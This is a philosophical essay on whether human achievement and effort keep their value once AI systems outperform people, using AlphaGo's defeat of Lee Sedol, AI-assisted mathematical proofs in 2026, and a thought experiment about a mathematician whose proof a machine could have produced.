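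Lee has since described his loss in different ways. In a New York Times interview, which appeared in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's personality, but AlphaGo was merely efficient. He made a similar complaint in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, adding that learning Go from AI was like looking at the answer sheet. He gave a different reason to the Korean reporter 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had wanted to advance the technique of Go and show other players the way, and he felt this had become impossible once everyone had to follow the machine. He would still play the match again, though, and calls it an honour.

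Lee has regretted losing his rank, his enjoyment and his part in developing the game. Someone could lose one of these and keep the others. A casual player never had a rank or a following, but she might stop enjoying Go if she thought of it as an exam whose answers were already known.

### Being the greatest of all time

Karlan thinks the most natural reading of Lee's 2019 remark is that it was about rank. Being the best Go player ever seems to be a separate achievement from playing very well, and a harder one. If AlphaGo counts as a player, no human will ever again be the greatest of all time.

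His first reply is that rank adds little to the value of the performances that earn it. Suppose there are only five Go players in the universe and all of them are bad. One of them is the greatest of all time, but that is worth next to nothing. Now suppose that two superb players meet in a gruelling series of games and one of them always wins by a tiny margin. The winner's achievement may be slightly more valuable, but most of the value is in the games that both of them played.

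This is convincing, and very few people could have suffered this loss. The five-hundredth best player in Korea was never going to be the greatest of all time, so AlphaGo did not take that prospect from her. But Lee's rank had also been his evidence of how good his play was, which Karlan's two cases leave out. At a meeting with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in 2026, Lee said that he used to be proud of his creative play but that the match made him feel like a frog in a well, which takes its small surroundings for the world (경향신문, *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌···“AI로 새로운 르네상스” “생각 주도권 뺏겨선 안 돼*, 2026).

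AlphaGo revealed that the best human play was further from the best possible play than people had thought, though it did not make any of Lee's old games worse. Bradford explains the value of achievement without appeal to the product, so on that view the discovery does not change the value of Lee's achievements. It matters more if, as Danaher and Nyholm think, a better product makes for a greater achievement. Karlan himself says that part of the value of high-level Go lies in the game records, which people study for their beauty and strategy. Records of human games are now second best to those of machine games, at least as lessons in strategy.

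Karlan next replies that AlphaGo may not belong in the ranking, because it may not achieve anything. The program did not find it difficult, in any obvious sense, to learn Go or play it well. It also seems to lack the beliefs and reasons that competent causation requires. Dean describes how AlphaGo learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million human moves, improved by playing against itself and then searched ahead from the current position. She broadly agrees with an engineer who called it a very simple program.

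If that is right, nobody owes AlphaGo the praise that a human champion would receive. But Lee complained that he could not win, and an opponent can be unbeatable without achieving anything, like the wall in his tennis comparison. The reply also depends on what machines are like now. Karlan sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently complicated AI system could not have agency, and a superintelligence might well act on reasons. Its victories could then meet the competence condition, even if they were too easy to meet Bradford's difficulty condition.

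Karlan's third reply, that a fighter jet does not diminish the fastest sprinter, doesn't depend on what kind of thing the machine is. One objection is that people have always known they were slower than horses, whereas thinking was supposed to be uniquely human. Karlan answers that perfectionism tells people to develop capacities that are essentially or distinctively human, and these need not be uniquely human. If aliens turned out to have the same power of will, it would be no less worthwhile for people to exercise theirs. He grants that something is lost when no human can be the best Go player, human or machine, but thinks the loss is too small to justify despair.

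That seems right about rank, but it doesn't answer Lee's later complaint. He wanted to show other players what Go could be, and someone can do that without being the best. A weaker player who finds a new opening contributes something to everyone who plays the game. In this respect Lee is more like a scientist than a sprinter, because if a program has already found every opening worth finding, he can no longer make that contribution, however well he plays.

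### Players who carried on

A better machine might also make an activity too easy. If players can memorise what a program recommends, playing Go at a high level may stop being much of an achievement. Karlan thinks this worry is misplaced because people are still far from the limits of their ability. When better training makes one level of play easy, the best players go on to a harder one. Vaulting, for example, is still difficult, even though the best vaults of the 1940s might look childish beside what gymnasts do today.

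Reports about Go fit this. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* says that other professionals began to play better after AI arrived, but gives no figures. In a discussion covered by *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), Lee described the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, whom many regard as the best player alive, as the difference between heaven and earth. He also said that Go shows how quickly people improve when they study AI.

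This is one retired champion's opinion of a younger one, and the best players might have improved over ten years anyway. A more reliable test is to use the same strong program to score professionals' moves from before and after 2016. If the scores rose suddenly once players could train with AI, ordinary progress would be unlikely to explain the rise.

Better moves would show greater skill at choosing moves, but not necessarily greater achievement. Someone who has memorised a program's opening plays well without having found the moves, like a doctor who reads out an app's advice. Counting moves that no professional had played before helps a little, because it shows whether players have left old habits behind, but it doesn't show who thought of the new moves. In *8 years later* (2024), an essay for Google, Lee writes that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and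 ideas, and Karlan notes that chess players have taken openings from their own programs. The credit for such an opening belongs partly to the program. But a player cannot consult the program during the match, and after the opening she has to deal with positions she has never seen, against an opponent who may have studied the same program.

People have not given up chess either, although Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Karlan cites a 2020 press report that chess had never been more popular, based on registrations on the largest chess website. Those registrations include people who soon gave up, and the pandemic was keeping many people at home that year. Still, two decades of unbeatable programs had not deterred newcomers. Grandmasters also continue to play each other for large prizes, and when traditional chess produces too many draws, players turn to faster forms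 of the game.

Lee's older brother still plays Go professionally and trains with AI. Lee's own Go academy for children had about a dozen branches in 2024, so some parents still want their children to learn the game, but this doesn't show whether more or fewer people play than in 2016.

Figures like these count against the prediction that people will give up whatever machines do better, but they are not evidence that what people keep doing is valuable. Millions of people buy lottery tickets, but that does not make buying one an achievement. Likewise, Go did not lose its value when Lee stopped enjoying it. The popularity of an activity bears directly on its value only on some theories. A hedonist will care how much people enjoy chess, and a desire theorist will care whether they want to be good at it. Karlan acknowledges that despair about AI could destroy the value of an achievement if that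 value came from enjoying the process, but he finds this view of value implausibly subjective.

We can't tell from Lee's story whether AlphaGo caused his loss of enjoyment, because he had other grievances and nobody can rerun his career without the match. Experiments with generative AI, which writes text or produces images on request, can provide better evidence of cause. Researchers can randomly assign some people to work with such a system and others to work alone, then ask both groups how interesting they find the next task. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that using the system affects motivation. But these experiments involve a short session with a helpful tool, whereas Lee faced an opponent that made years of training seem pointless. People who have just had help may also find unaided work dull because it is slower, even if they value doing it well as much as before.

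### Sprinters, messengers and protein structures

The sprinter comparison works because the point of a race is to find out who can run fastest, not to get someone to the other end of the track. A jet that covers the distance sooner therefore doesn't do the sprinter's job. A messenger who carries letters to the next town may be just as fast as the sprinter and train just as hard, but her employer wants the letters delivered and has no reason to keep paying her once a rider on horseback can deliver them sooner.

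Karlan's own example is predicting protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and working out the shape from the sequence used to require great skill and ingenuity. DeepMind's program AlphaFold now predicts the shapes accurately. Karlan thinks that learning to predict them could still be a valuable achievement, for the same reason that sprinting is. But universities pay molecular biologists because their results are useful to biology, and may stop paying if a program supplies the results. Predicting structures would then become a game that people could play for its own sake, in their own time.

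He calls this displacement, and thinks it a much better reason for concern than the loss of rank. A machine first outperforms people, and then people stop doing the work, although it is still as difficult and skilful as before. Very few people can spend forty hours a week on protein folding if nobody pays them to. A biologist with a private income who carries on also loses something. Her predictions are as competent as they ever were, but nobody learns anything from them any more, so by Danaher and Nyholm's standard the value of her output has fallen.

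The sprinter's example is therefore a good guide to activities where the result is a person doing something, such as winning a race or a chess title, but a poor guide to medicine, engineering and most of science, where the people who benefit do not much mind who or what produced the result. Many of the achievements people are proudest of are of this second kind.

### Who loses most

Karlan expects the losses to be unequal. Great achievements usually take years of training, and training costs money. If AI makes training more effective but only some people can afford the best systems, those people will pull ahead. He thinks this will do the most damage where success means outdoing others, as in Go or competition for a university post. He compares it to motor racing, where a talented child whose family can't pay for years of karting has little chance. The same effort would then bring much less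 to one person than to another, as with the two poets in Hirji's example.

Karlan accepts that this need not happen if the technology is cheap and helps beginners catch up. Chess websites already give everyone the advice of programs that no grandmaster can beat. But he said he would be very surprised to see free equivalents of AlphaGo for Go players in the near future, which was too pessimistic. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a demonstration in March 2026 in which Lee had an AI system build a Go program in about twenty minutes just by talking to it. The system used a freely available engine, and Lee's impression was that the program played better than the AlphaGo he had faced.

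Mathematics is a better example of the worry. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers with solutions to open problems, written by a model it had not made public. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the following days. One of them, Xiaolei Wu, had tried many times to solve one of the problems with ChatGPT, and guessed that he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough computing time. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, fears that the growing influence of AI companies will increase inequality among researchers, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

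This kind of inequality depends on people still having something to add. A mathematician with a better model has an advantage over one with a worse model only while mathematicians still contribute to the proofs. If a superintelligence proved theorems without help, access to it would no longer let anyone prove them first, and the well-connected would have lost that chance too. In games the inequality could last indefinitely, since people would go on competing with each other and some would have better coaches.

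### Being first

People can compete for a chess title again and again, but a discovery can be made only once. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, by the philosopher Lederman, starts from the race to the South Pole. Roald Amundsen reached the pole in December 1911 with skis and dog sleds. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, after his motor sleds had failed and his party had hauled their loads by hand. He was devastated to find Amundsen's flag, and he died on the way back. On Bradford's account, Scott's journey was at least as much of an achievement as Amundsen's, because it was gruelling and took great skill. But Scott wrote that he had reached an awful place "without the reward of priority".

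Lederman grew up thinking of discovery as one of the great prizes of life, and the number of worthwhile discoveries is limited. If machines make all of them, nobody will be able to lead a life like the explorer Amundsen's. Lederman once thought this would be an irreparable loss, until he considered Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved perhaps millions of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, since Fleming, unlike the alien, relieved a great deal of human suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy, the understanding it gives and the problems it solves, and that being first doesn't matter in itself.

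The example does show that being first in the history of the universe is worth very little. The same seems true of reaching the South Pole. If an unknown sailor had got there in 1890 and died without telling anyone, Amundsen's journey would have been hardly less impressive. But the alien and the sailor, unlike AI systems, kept their discoveries to themselves. Suppose the alien had landed in 1920 and given everyone penicillin. Fleming might still have noticed the mould in his dish in 1928 and worked out what it did, just as cleverly, but he would have saved nobody.

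AI companies announce their machines' results, so these machines resemble the alien who landed. A scientist whom such a machine beats to a discovery loses nearly everything that, by Lederman's standard, made Fleming's discovery matter. She keeps her understanding, and the joy of working out the answer if she hasn't already heard it. Lederman is right that being first matters less than what a discovery brings about, but that is limited comfort because whoever comes second usually brings about less.

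He does not claim that nothing is lost. He thinks that some understanding is good in itself, whoever had it first, and that people might come to value mathematics for the understanding it gives them. But this consoles him little, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it. He compares his feelings to those of old people in his wife's family's valley in the Italian Alps, where the local dialects are dying out. They reasonably mourn the dialects, but they don't wish to go back fifty years, when meals were uncertain. He suspects that he and Lee are out of date, and that a later culture will rightly revise their values.

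That may well be true of the wish to be first. It is less plausible for the wish to find something out on other people's behalf, since people who had this wish wanted more than a prize. Lederman treats work that serves other people's needs as good in itself, but discovery as good only for its effects. Someone trying to cure a disease is both serving other people's needs and trying to discover something.

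### Mathematicians in 2026

By the end of 2026, mathematicians had begun to face this situation. According to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers in October. It has since retracted some of them because of mistakes, but others, if correct, would be impressive enough to earn a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in the subject.

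Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community certified it the next day. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was thrilled to see the problem solved but called AI's part in it "slightly unsatisfying". He pointed out that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

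These results do not mean that machines now outperform people at everything, or even at everything in mathematics. Machines clearly outperform people at Go. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but Alpöge chose the approach that led to the proof. The professor who wrote the CNA article, a mathematician for 45 years, thinks that current models would not have come up with the questions needed to invent compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster medical scans. The comparison is even less clear outside such abstract fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

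It is unclear how much of the proof is Alpöge's achievement. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that, after graduating in 2014, he told an interviewer he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

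A jockey achieves something by winning a race, although the horse does the running. But a jockey knows what the horse is doing, and competence, in Bradford's sense, requires well-founded beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result. Alpöge had such beliefs about the choice of approach, but for much of the rest he had only the computer's confirmation that the argument worked. Finding the approach is therefore clearly his achievement, while the proof as a whole is only partly his. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes both the loss of "a principal guiding light" and the dawn of something far greater across science.

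Alessandro Masullo's situation is closer to Scott's. He had worked on the problem without AI for almost twelve years and was planning another year of work with his former supervisor, Brian Conrad. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft, and several people soon reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* adds that one page contains a note to state and prove the main theorems, so it is far from certain that he would have succeeded.

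If Masullo succeeds, his proof could still teach mathematicians a good deal, because it uses a completely different approach from Alpöge's and covers a broader family of functions. It would also be an extraordinary achievement by Bradford's standard, regardless of what Claude did first. But Masullo can no longer be the first to tell people that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The announcement also took away the time he would normally have had to correct the draft before strangers read it. In the manuscript, he tells discouraged colleagues that they are still here and not going anywhere.

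Other mathematicians disagree about what they stand to lose. In the responses that Proofs and Prompts collected, Nicholas Williams writes that the aim must always be human understanding and that mathematicians must also decide which conjectures are good. But he feels that the era when the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart is ending, and that this is sad for those who like solving them. Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He accuses OpenAI of damaging the community for profit. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He concludes that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever still seems distinctively human, because that would leave them with less and less to do.

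Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. The popularity of chess does not refute this prediction about motivation. Children who take up chess can still hope to beat other children, but a student who takes up mathematics to solve open problems hopes to do something that a machine may do first. Within a few years, universities will be able to see whether fewer students apply to study mathematics, which will show whether the incentive has weakened but not whether the students who stay away are making a mistake.

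Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has less sympathy with the complaints. When a group called the Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians had not asked OpenAI to do this work, he joked about the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his new identities. But Ramanujan left plenty of problems for other people, and a machine that solved them all would leave none.

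Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly for the practical reason that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many other things, some of them useful. He adds that this reason doesn't apply to anyone who is happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well. Caraiani's reason is harder to set aside. She says that the role of mathematics was always to build structures and understand them, not just to prove results, and that this was partly a way of understanding the universe. People who want to understand the universe don't get what they want if a machine understands it for them.

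Unlike discovery, understanding remains just as available to others after one person achieves it. Students still grasp for themselves why there are infinitely many primes, more than two thousand years after Euclid proved it. The danger is that the machines' results will become too hard to follow. Lederman fears that a superintelligence's projects would be as alien to him as human ones are to a cockroach, so he could no longer feel part of a common effort, even as a minor contributor. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, already has a mild version of this problem. One of OpenAI's October proofs settled a special case of a famous conjecture and simplified his own work, but he doubts that anyone understands the proof.

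That may be temporary. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, and researchers have begun producing shorter versions, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Machines may well become better than people at simplifying and explaining proofs too. A student taught by such a machine would still have to understand the proofs herself, and some of that would still be hard.

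## Whether redundant effort can still be an achievement

Strictly, effort is redundant only if the result would have come about just as well without it. Many people would call Alessandro Masullo's effort redundant if he finishes his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he will have spent years working towards a result that other mathematicians already had. They might say the same of someone who could have asked a machine for a proof but preferred to find one, or of someone who worked while a machine was ready to take over. Not all of these people's efforts are redundant in the strict sense, and they also differ in what they cause, how hard the work is and what anyone else gains from it.

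### One theorem, four machines

Suppose a mathematician called Nora spends almost three years proving a conjecture about networks. The theorem saves telephone companies a million pounds a year on routing calls. A machine could prove the same conjecture in an afternoon, but Nora never uses it, and every line of her proof would be the same whatever the machine did.

The machine may stay idle because nobody asks it about the conjecture. It may have published a proof that Nora has never read, before she began. It may be a backup that will prove the conjecture if she gives up or misses a three-year deadline, which she beats by a month. Or it may work on the conjecture at the same time as Nora, without any contact between them, and finish on the same day.

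When the machine is idle, Nora's effort may not be redundant, because the machine could have done the work but might not have. Her work is worth a million pounds a year to the companies if nobody would ever have asked the machine, but only about £19,000, one week's worth, if one of them would have asked it a week after she finished.

The backup case is odder, because the value she adds depends on what we compare her attempt with. If she had failed, the companies would have got the theorem a month later, so her success is worth about £83,000 to them. But if she had never tried, the machine would have proved it on the first afternoon, so her attempt cost the companies almost three years of savings, or about £2.9 million. Her attempt is redundant in the strict sense, even though the machine never did anything.

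### What Nora causes

To achieve a result, a person must competently cause it. The simplest test of whether one thing caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first. By that test, Nora's theorem is not her achievement, because with the backup in place the companies would have had it anyway.

Philosophers have long known that the test goes wrong in cases like this. In their stock example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy, but Suzy plainly broke it. David Lewis, who did the most to develop the idea that effects depend on their causes, called this preemption and revised his theory more than once to account for it. Ned Hall later argued that people have two concepts of causation. One is dependence, where the effect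 would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, where a process runs from the cause to the effect. Suzy produces the shattering even though it doesn't depend on her.

Competence in an achievement seems to depend on how the agent produces the result. Von Kriegstein reports that Bradford gives a belief more weight when it covers more of the causal chain from the agent's actions to the product. Nora's actions lead to her proof through her lemmas, and the backup machine is not part of that chain. She would understand her proof just as well if she wrongly believed that no such machine existed.

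Bradford's view that winning a close race is an achievement, even though the winner might easily have lost, also favours Nora. Bradford is concerned with whether the winner would have won again, not with redundancy, which is a matter of whether someone else would have won instead. But the winner of a close race is redundant too, since someone else would have won if the winner had tripped, and nobody thinks less of the victory for that.

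Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment about responsibility is a parallel case. A man is ready to make Jones do something if Jones shows any sign of not doing it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so the man never intervenes. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he could not have avoided doing it. Philosophers still argue about whether Jones really had no alternative. But if Frankfurt is right, and if achievement is the positive side of responsibility, as Danaher and Nyholm think, then a backup that never acts does not reduce the credit Nora deserves.

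If the machine published first, Nora is in Billy's position. Everyone who cared about the theorem already knew it when her proof arrived, so she neither produced that knowledge nor made any difference to it. She did produce a second proof and her own understanding of why the theorem is true. Whether she achieved anything therefore depends on which product one has in mind. G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery. It is hard to deny that finding those results almost alone was a great achievement. But Ramanujan did not give them to mathematicians in Europe, who already had them. (A machine that kept its proof secret, like the alien who discovered penicillin before Fleming, would leave Nora's contribution intact.)

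In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Mathematicians credit both men, even though the theorem would still have been proved that year if only one of them had worked on it.

When two stones hit a bottle at the same instant, philosophers disagree about whether each of them breaks it or only the pair does. If two proofs of a theorem appear on the same day, the same dispute arises about whether each proof made the theorem known or only the pair did. It doesn't arise about who wrote the proofs, because there are two of them and Nora wrote one. If she and the machine had instead divided up the lemmas of a single proof, she would share the credit for it, as Alpöge does with Claude.

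### Whether the work is still hard

Danaher and Nyholm write that automation severs the causal connection between people and outputs. Of Nora's four machines, only the one that publishes first severs such a connection, and it separates her from the public result, not from her own proof. A defender of redundant effort must also show that Nora's work was difficult.

Bradford's example of washing all one's clothes in a basin with a washboard is more extreme than home baking. She accepts that this would be an achievement because it would be very difficult, and she treats whether anyone has reason to do it as a separate question. If doing laundry this way qualifies, a proof that took three years certainly does, regardless of what the machine was doing.

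One might object that the proof was difficult only because Nora made it so. Von Kriegstein points out that writers on achievement have not carefully distinguished the effort someone spends from the least effort the achievement required. The two differ greatly here, since Nora spent three years and anyone who only wanted the conjecture proved could have asked a machine. Simon Keller ties the benefit of reaching a goal to the effort it requires, so on his view she would seem to gain almost nothing.

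That conclusion follows only if her achievement was to get the conjecture proved. If it was to work out a proof, the effort required is as great as ever, because nobody can work out a proof by asking for one. The agent-neutral measure of difficulty is ambiguous in the same way. It counts an activity as difficult if an average adult would be likely to fail at it, and an average adult would fail to work out the proof but could easily obtain it from the machine. We therefore can't use a theory of difficulty to decide whether working out the proof or obtaining it is the activity that matters.

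Von Kriegstein prefers to measure effort by the percentage of the available resources of a certain kind that someone puts into a task. For Nora, the relevant resources are her concentration and stamina, and she may have used nearly all of them in her three years of work. The idle machine is more powerful, but it is not a resource of that kind, so leaving it unused does not make her effort half-hearted, just as a runner does not try less hard by leaving a bicycle in the garage.

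He also rejects the idea that an achievement has to be rare. If proving a theorem counted for more because it stood out in a person's life, the best way to have great achievements would be to do little most of the time. People who succeed regularly may stop appreciating their successes, but that doesn't make the successes any smaller. The same is true when success becomes common in the world. If machines prove a thousand theorems a day, Nora's colleagues may not be impressed by her proof, but it is no less of an achievement.

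None of this shows that every effort a machine could have saved adds to an achievement. Von Kriegstein quotes an example from Douglas Portmore, in which someone can solve very simple sums either with pencil and paper or by buying a calculator. Portmore says that using the pencil takes more effort and is more tedious, but isn't more difficult. Suppose that Nora's proof requires her to check forty thousand trivial cases. Checking them by hand would take her an extra year and contribute no new ideas to the proof.

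Bradford would presumably answer that a year of boredom takes a lot of will. Hirji's account draws a finer distinction, because it requires an achievement to test the limit of a capacity worth exercising. Finding the idea that reduced the problem to forty thousand cases tests the limit of Nora's mathematical ability, but checking the cases does not. Nora could therefore hand the checking to the machine and lose very little.

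Thomas Hurka reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He agrees with Bradford that difficult activity can be good even when its goal is trivial, but in *Games and the Good* (2006) he explains much of its value by its complexity. A difficult activity tends to involve an elaborate structure of means and ends, in which each step serves a further one. Nora's lemmas have this structure, but the forty thousand checks do not. According to Hirji, Hurka also ties practical perfection to reaching one's goals with a justified belief that one's actions will succeed. The backup justifies Nora in believing that somebody or something will prove the theorem, but she has to do the mathematics to be justified in believing that her own argument works.

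The machine can still make Nora's task a little easier. If it has already published a proof, she knows that the conjecture is true, even without reading the proof, and needn't waste months looking for a counterexample. If it is a backup, less depends on her success. Similarly, a climber who uses a rope only to catch falls, and never to rest or pull on, has climbed the route by her own strength. But climbing it without a rope is more frightening, and climbers regard it as a different feat.

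An idle machine might even make the work harder, because Nora has to resist using it for three years. Bradford counts resisting temptation as an exertion of the will, so on Bradford's account this adds to the difficulty. But this kind of difficulty doesn't seem to make the proof a greater piece of mathematics, because it is, in Hirji's terms, extrinsic to proving theorems, much as Judith's chores were extrinsic to writing poetry.

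### Costs that nobody had to pay

The more serious case against redundant effort concerns the point of the difficulty. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, discuss drugs that make people more willing to work, and ask whether someone who trains for a marathon on such a drug deserves less praise. Like Danaher and Nyholm, they treat effort as only one kind of cost. Praise also depends on the strength of a person's commitment, meaning how far they put the end first, and on how valuable the end is. They suggest that these factors combine roughly as follows:

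praise = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the end

Because the value of the end multiplies everything else, a worthless end earns no praise, however much someone sacrifices for it. An example borrowed from John Rawls is a person who devotes herself to counting blades of grass. If proving a theorem that everyone already has is as worthless as counting grass, then Nora deserves no praise when the machine publishes first.

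But the formula refers to the value of the end, not the value that the person adds. Knowing the theorem is valuable no matter who proved it. The harsh result follows only if we replace the value of the end Nora pursued with the value she herself added. Maslen and colleagues give a reason not to do this, since they think praise should not depend too much on luck. If the parallel machine had broken down on the last morning, Nora's proof would have been worth a million pounds a year to the companies, even though she would have done nothing differently. It would be strange if the breakdown greatly changed how much praise she deserved.

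Maslen and colleagues think that it can be wrong to refuse an easier method. They imagine John, who wants to develop a treatment for a deadly virus. He can use a new tool that would make the calculations much easier, or do them all by hand, which he may not manage and which would put hundreds of lives at risk. They call choosing to work by hand "reckless and wasteful", and say that nobody should increase costs recklessly or gratuitously.

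Danaher and Nyholm take from Maslen and colleagues the principle that effort or sacrifice counts towards an achievement only if it isn't arbitrary. Otherwise people could earn more praise just by making things harder for themselves. This principle is stricter than Maslen and colleagues' own verdict on John, whom they would still praise if he succeeded, though less than if he had used the tool. On their view, needless effort or sacrifice reduces the praise for a success but doesn't eliminate it.

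John's choice is both reckless and wasteful. It is reckless because people may die if he fails. A reliable backup would remove much of that danger, although the patients would still have to wait. It is wasteful because he could spend the time on something better. Maslen and colleagues point out that he would deserve more praise for developing three vaccines than for developing one with the same resources. But if machines could also develop the other two vaccines, and do everything else useful that John might turn to, he would have no better use for his time. The objection that he is wasting time is therefore strongest while machines can do only part of what needs doing.

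Nora could have had the theorem with almost no effort by asking the machine, but she wanted to prove it herself. Effort is arbitrary only relative to a goal. If her goal is for the companies to have the theorem, asking the machine is an easier way to achieve it, and refusing shows that she doesn't put that goal first. But asking the machine is not a way for her to prove the theorem, just as taking a bus is not a way to run a marathon, so her effort isn't arbitrary if proving it is her goal.

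This reply seems too permissive, because it would work for any restriction. If Nora wrote out her proof with her weaker left hand and said that doing so was her goal, she would have reached that goal too, through effort that was not arbitrary in relation to it. Hirji gives a reason not to let people's goals settle the matter. If an achievement were simply the reaching of a goal one had set oneself, Judith could have achieved more by expecting less of herself, which is perverse. So Nora's goal of proving the theorem unaided can't be enough. The restriction must also let her exercise an ability worth exercising.

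Blindfold chess shows that this standard is not too strict. Nobody needs to play without seeing the board, but doing so tests a player's memory and visualisation to the limit, and people rightly admire it. A mathematician who writes with her wrong hand tests nothing that matters to mathematics. Refusing the machine's help is about the least arbitrary restriction she could adopt, because she then has to do all the mathematics herself.

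Karlan imagines a violinist who comes into existence with a virtuoso's skills three seconds before going on stage, then plays a very difficult concerto flawlessly. Karlan thinks this is a real achievement, although the violinist has never struggled for anything. If he is right, achievements don't require effort, so the arbitrariness of someone's effort can't disqualify an achievement. Von Kriegstein would presumably say that the audience is only admiring the violinist's ability. Nora's case doesn't depend on who is right, because she did struggle.

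If Nora's end is to prove the theorem herself, as she replies, then the value in the formula is the value of her doing so, and she can't also count the companies' savings as the end that justified the cost. Danaher and Nyholm would probably put her proof alongside Lee's Go titles, as a neutral result that shows admirable qualities. When the machine is idle and nobody would have asked it, Nora can claim both kinds of value, because she has done the mathematics and given other people something they would have lacked.

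### Theories that require a difference

Some theories give redundant effort less credit because they hold that an achievement's value lies in its result. Hirji describes what Bradford calls the Simple Product View, on which an achievement is only as valuable as the end it accomplishes. A defender of this view may argue that climbing Everest is itself a valuable end because it displays courage or tenacity. Bradford suspects that any such explanation will ultimately appeal to difficulty.

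A stricter version would measure an achievement by the difference it made, so a result that would have come about anyway would count for nothing. This has an absurd consequence for the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896. Neither man made a difference to whether it was proved that year, so each man's achievement would be worth nothing, even though between them they gave mathematicians one of the great results of the century.

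More plausibly, the difference someone makes is one part of an achievement's value. Hirji illustrates Bradford's version of this view with two songwriters, Taylor and Katy, who work equally hard and write the best songs they can. Taylor is far more talented, and her songs delight millions of people. For Bradford, the two achievements have the same essential value, but Taylor's has more value overall because of what it gives to others. Redundancy would remove some of this additional value without reducing the essential value. So even Bradford, whose account is the most generous, can agree that Nora loses something when the machine publishes first.

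Hirji gives the product a larger role, but this need not make redundancy more harmful, because a product can be good without being needed. She describes a scientist who fails to discover a cure because a jealous colleague contaminates her samples. The scientist can't fully express her ability because her experiment never works. If the colleague had instead published the cure a week before her, her experiment would still have worked and shown how good she was. Similarly, Hirji's account requires Nora's proof to be excellent, which it can be even if it isn't the first.

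A second proof can also be useful. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs of the prime number theorem that avoided the complex analysis used in earlier proofs. Mathematicians had known for half a century that the theorem was true, but they learned something from the new approach, and it helped Selberg win a Fields Medal. So if a machine has proved a theorem before Nora, her proof is redundant only in what it shares with the machine's. This is limited comfort to her if the machine has already published proofs by every method she might have thought of.

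Theories of meaning in life divide over the same question. Aaron Smuts holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person is causally responsible for good, even if the same good would have come about without them. Ben Bramble holds that a life was meaningful as a whole if and only if the world was better in some way because the person existed. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, an angel comforts George Bailey by showing him how much worse his town would have been if he had never been born. If the angel had instead shown him another man doing all the same good in his place, George's life would still have had meaning on Smuts's view. On Bramble's view, it would have been meaningful as a whole only if the world was better in some other way because George existed.

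Smuts's view favors Nora when the machine is a backup, because she gave the companies their theorem. It doesn't help her much when the machine has published, because she is then not responsible for any of the savings. On Bramble's view, the machine in either case threatens the meaning she might have hoped to get from helping the companies, though her understanding or her colleagues' pleasure in the proof may still make the world better.

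Danaher and Nyholm mention a third kind of theory, which Steven Luper calls achievementism. In his view, achieving things is largely a matter of reaching one's goals, whatever those goals are worth. Danaher and Nyholm reject this because it would allow a successful serial killer to achieve as much as Einstein. But it does explain why two people can feel so differently about the same redundant work. A mathematician who wanted to prove the theorem has reached her goal, while one who wanted the companies to have it finds that the machine has done that for her.

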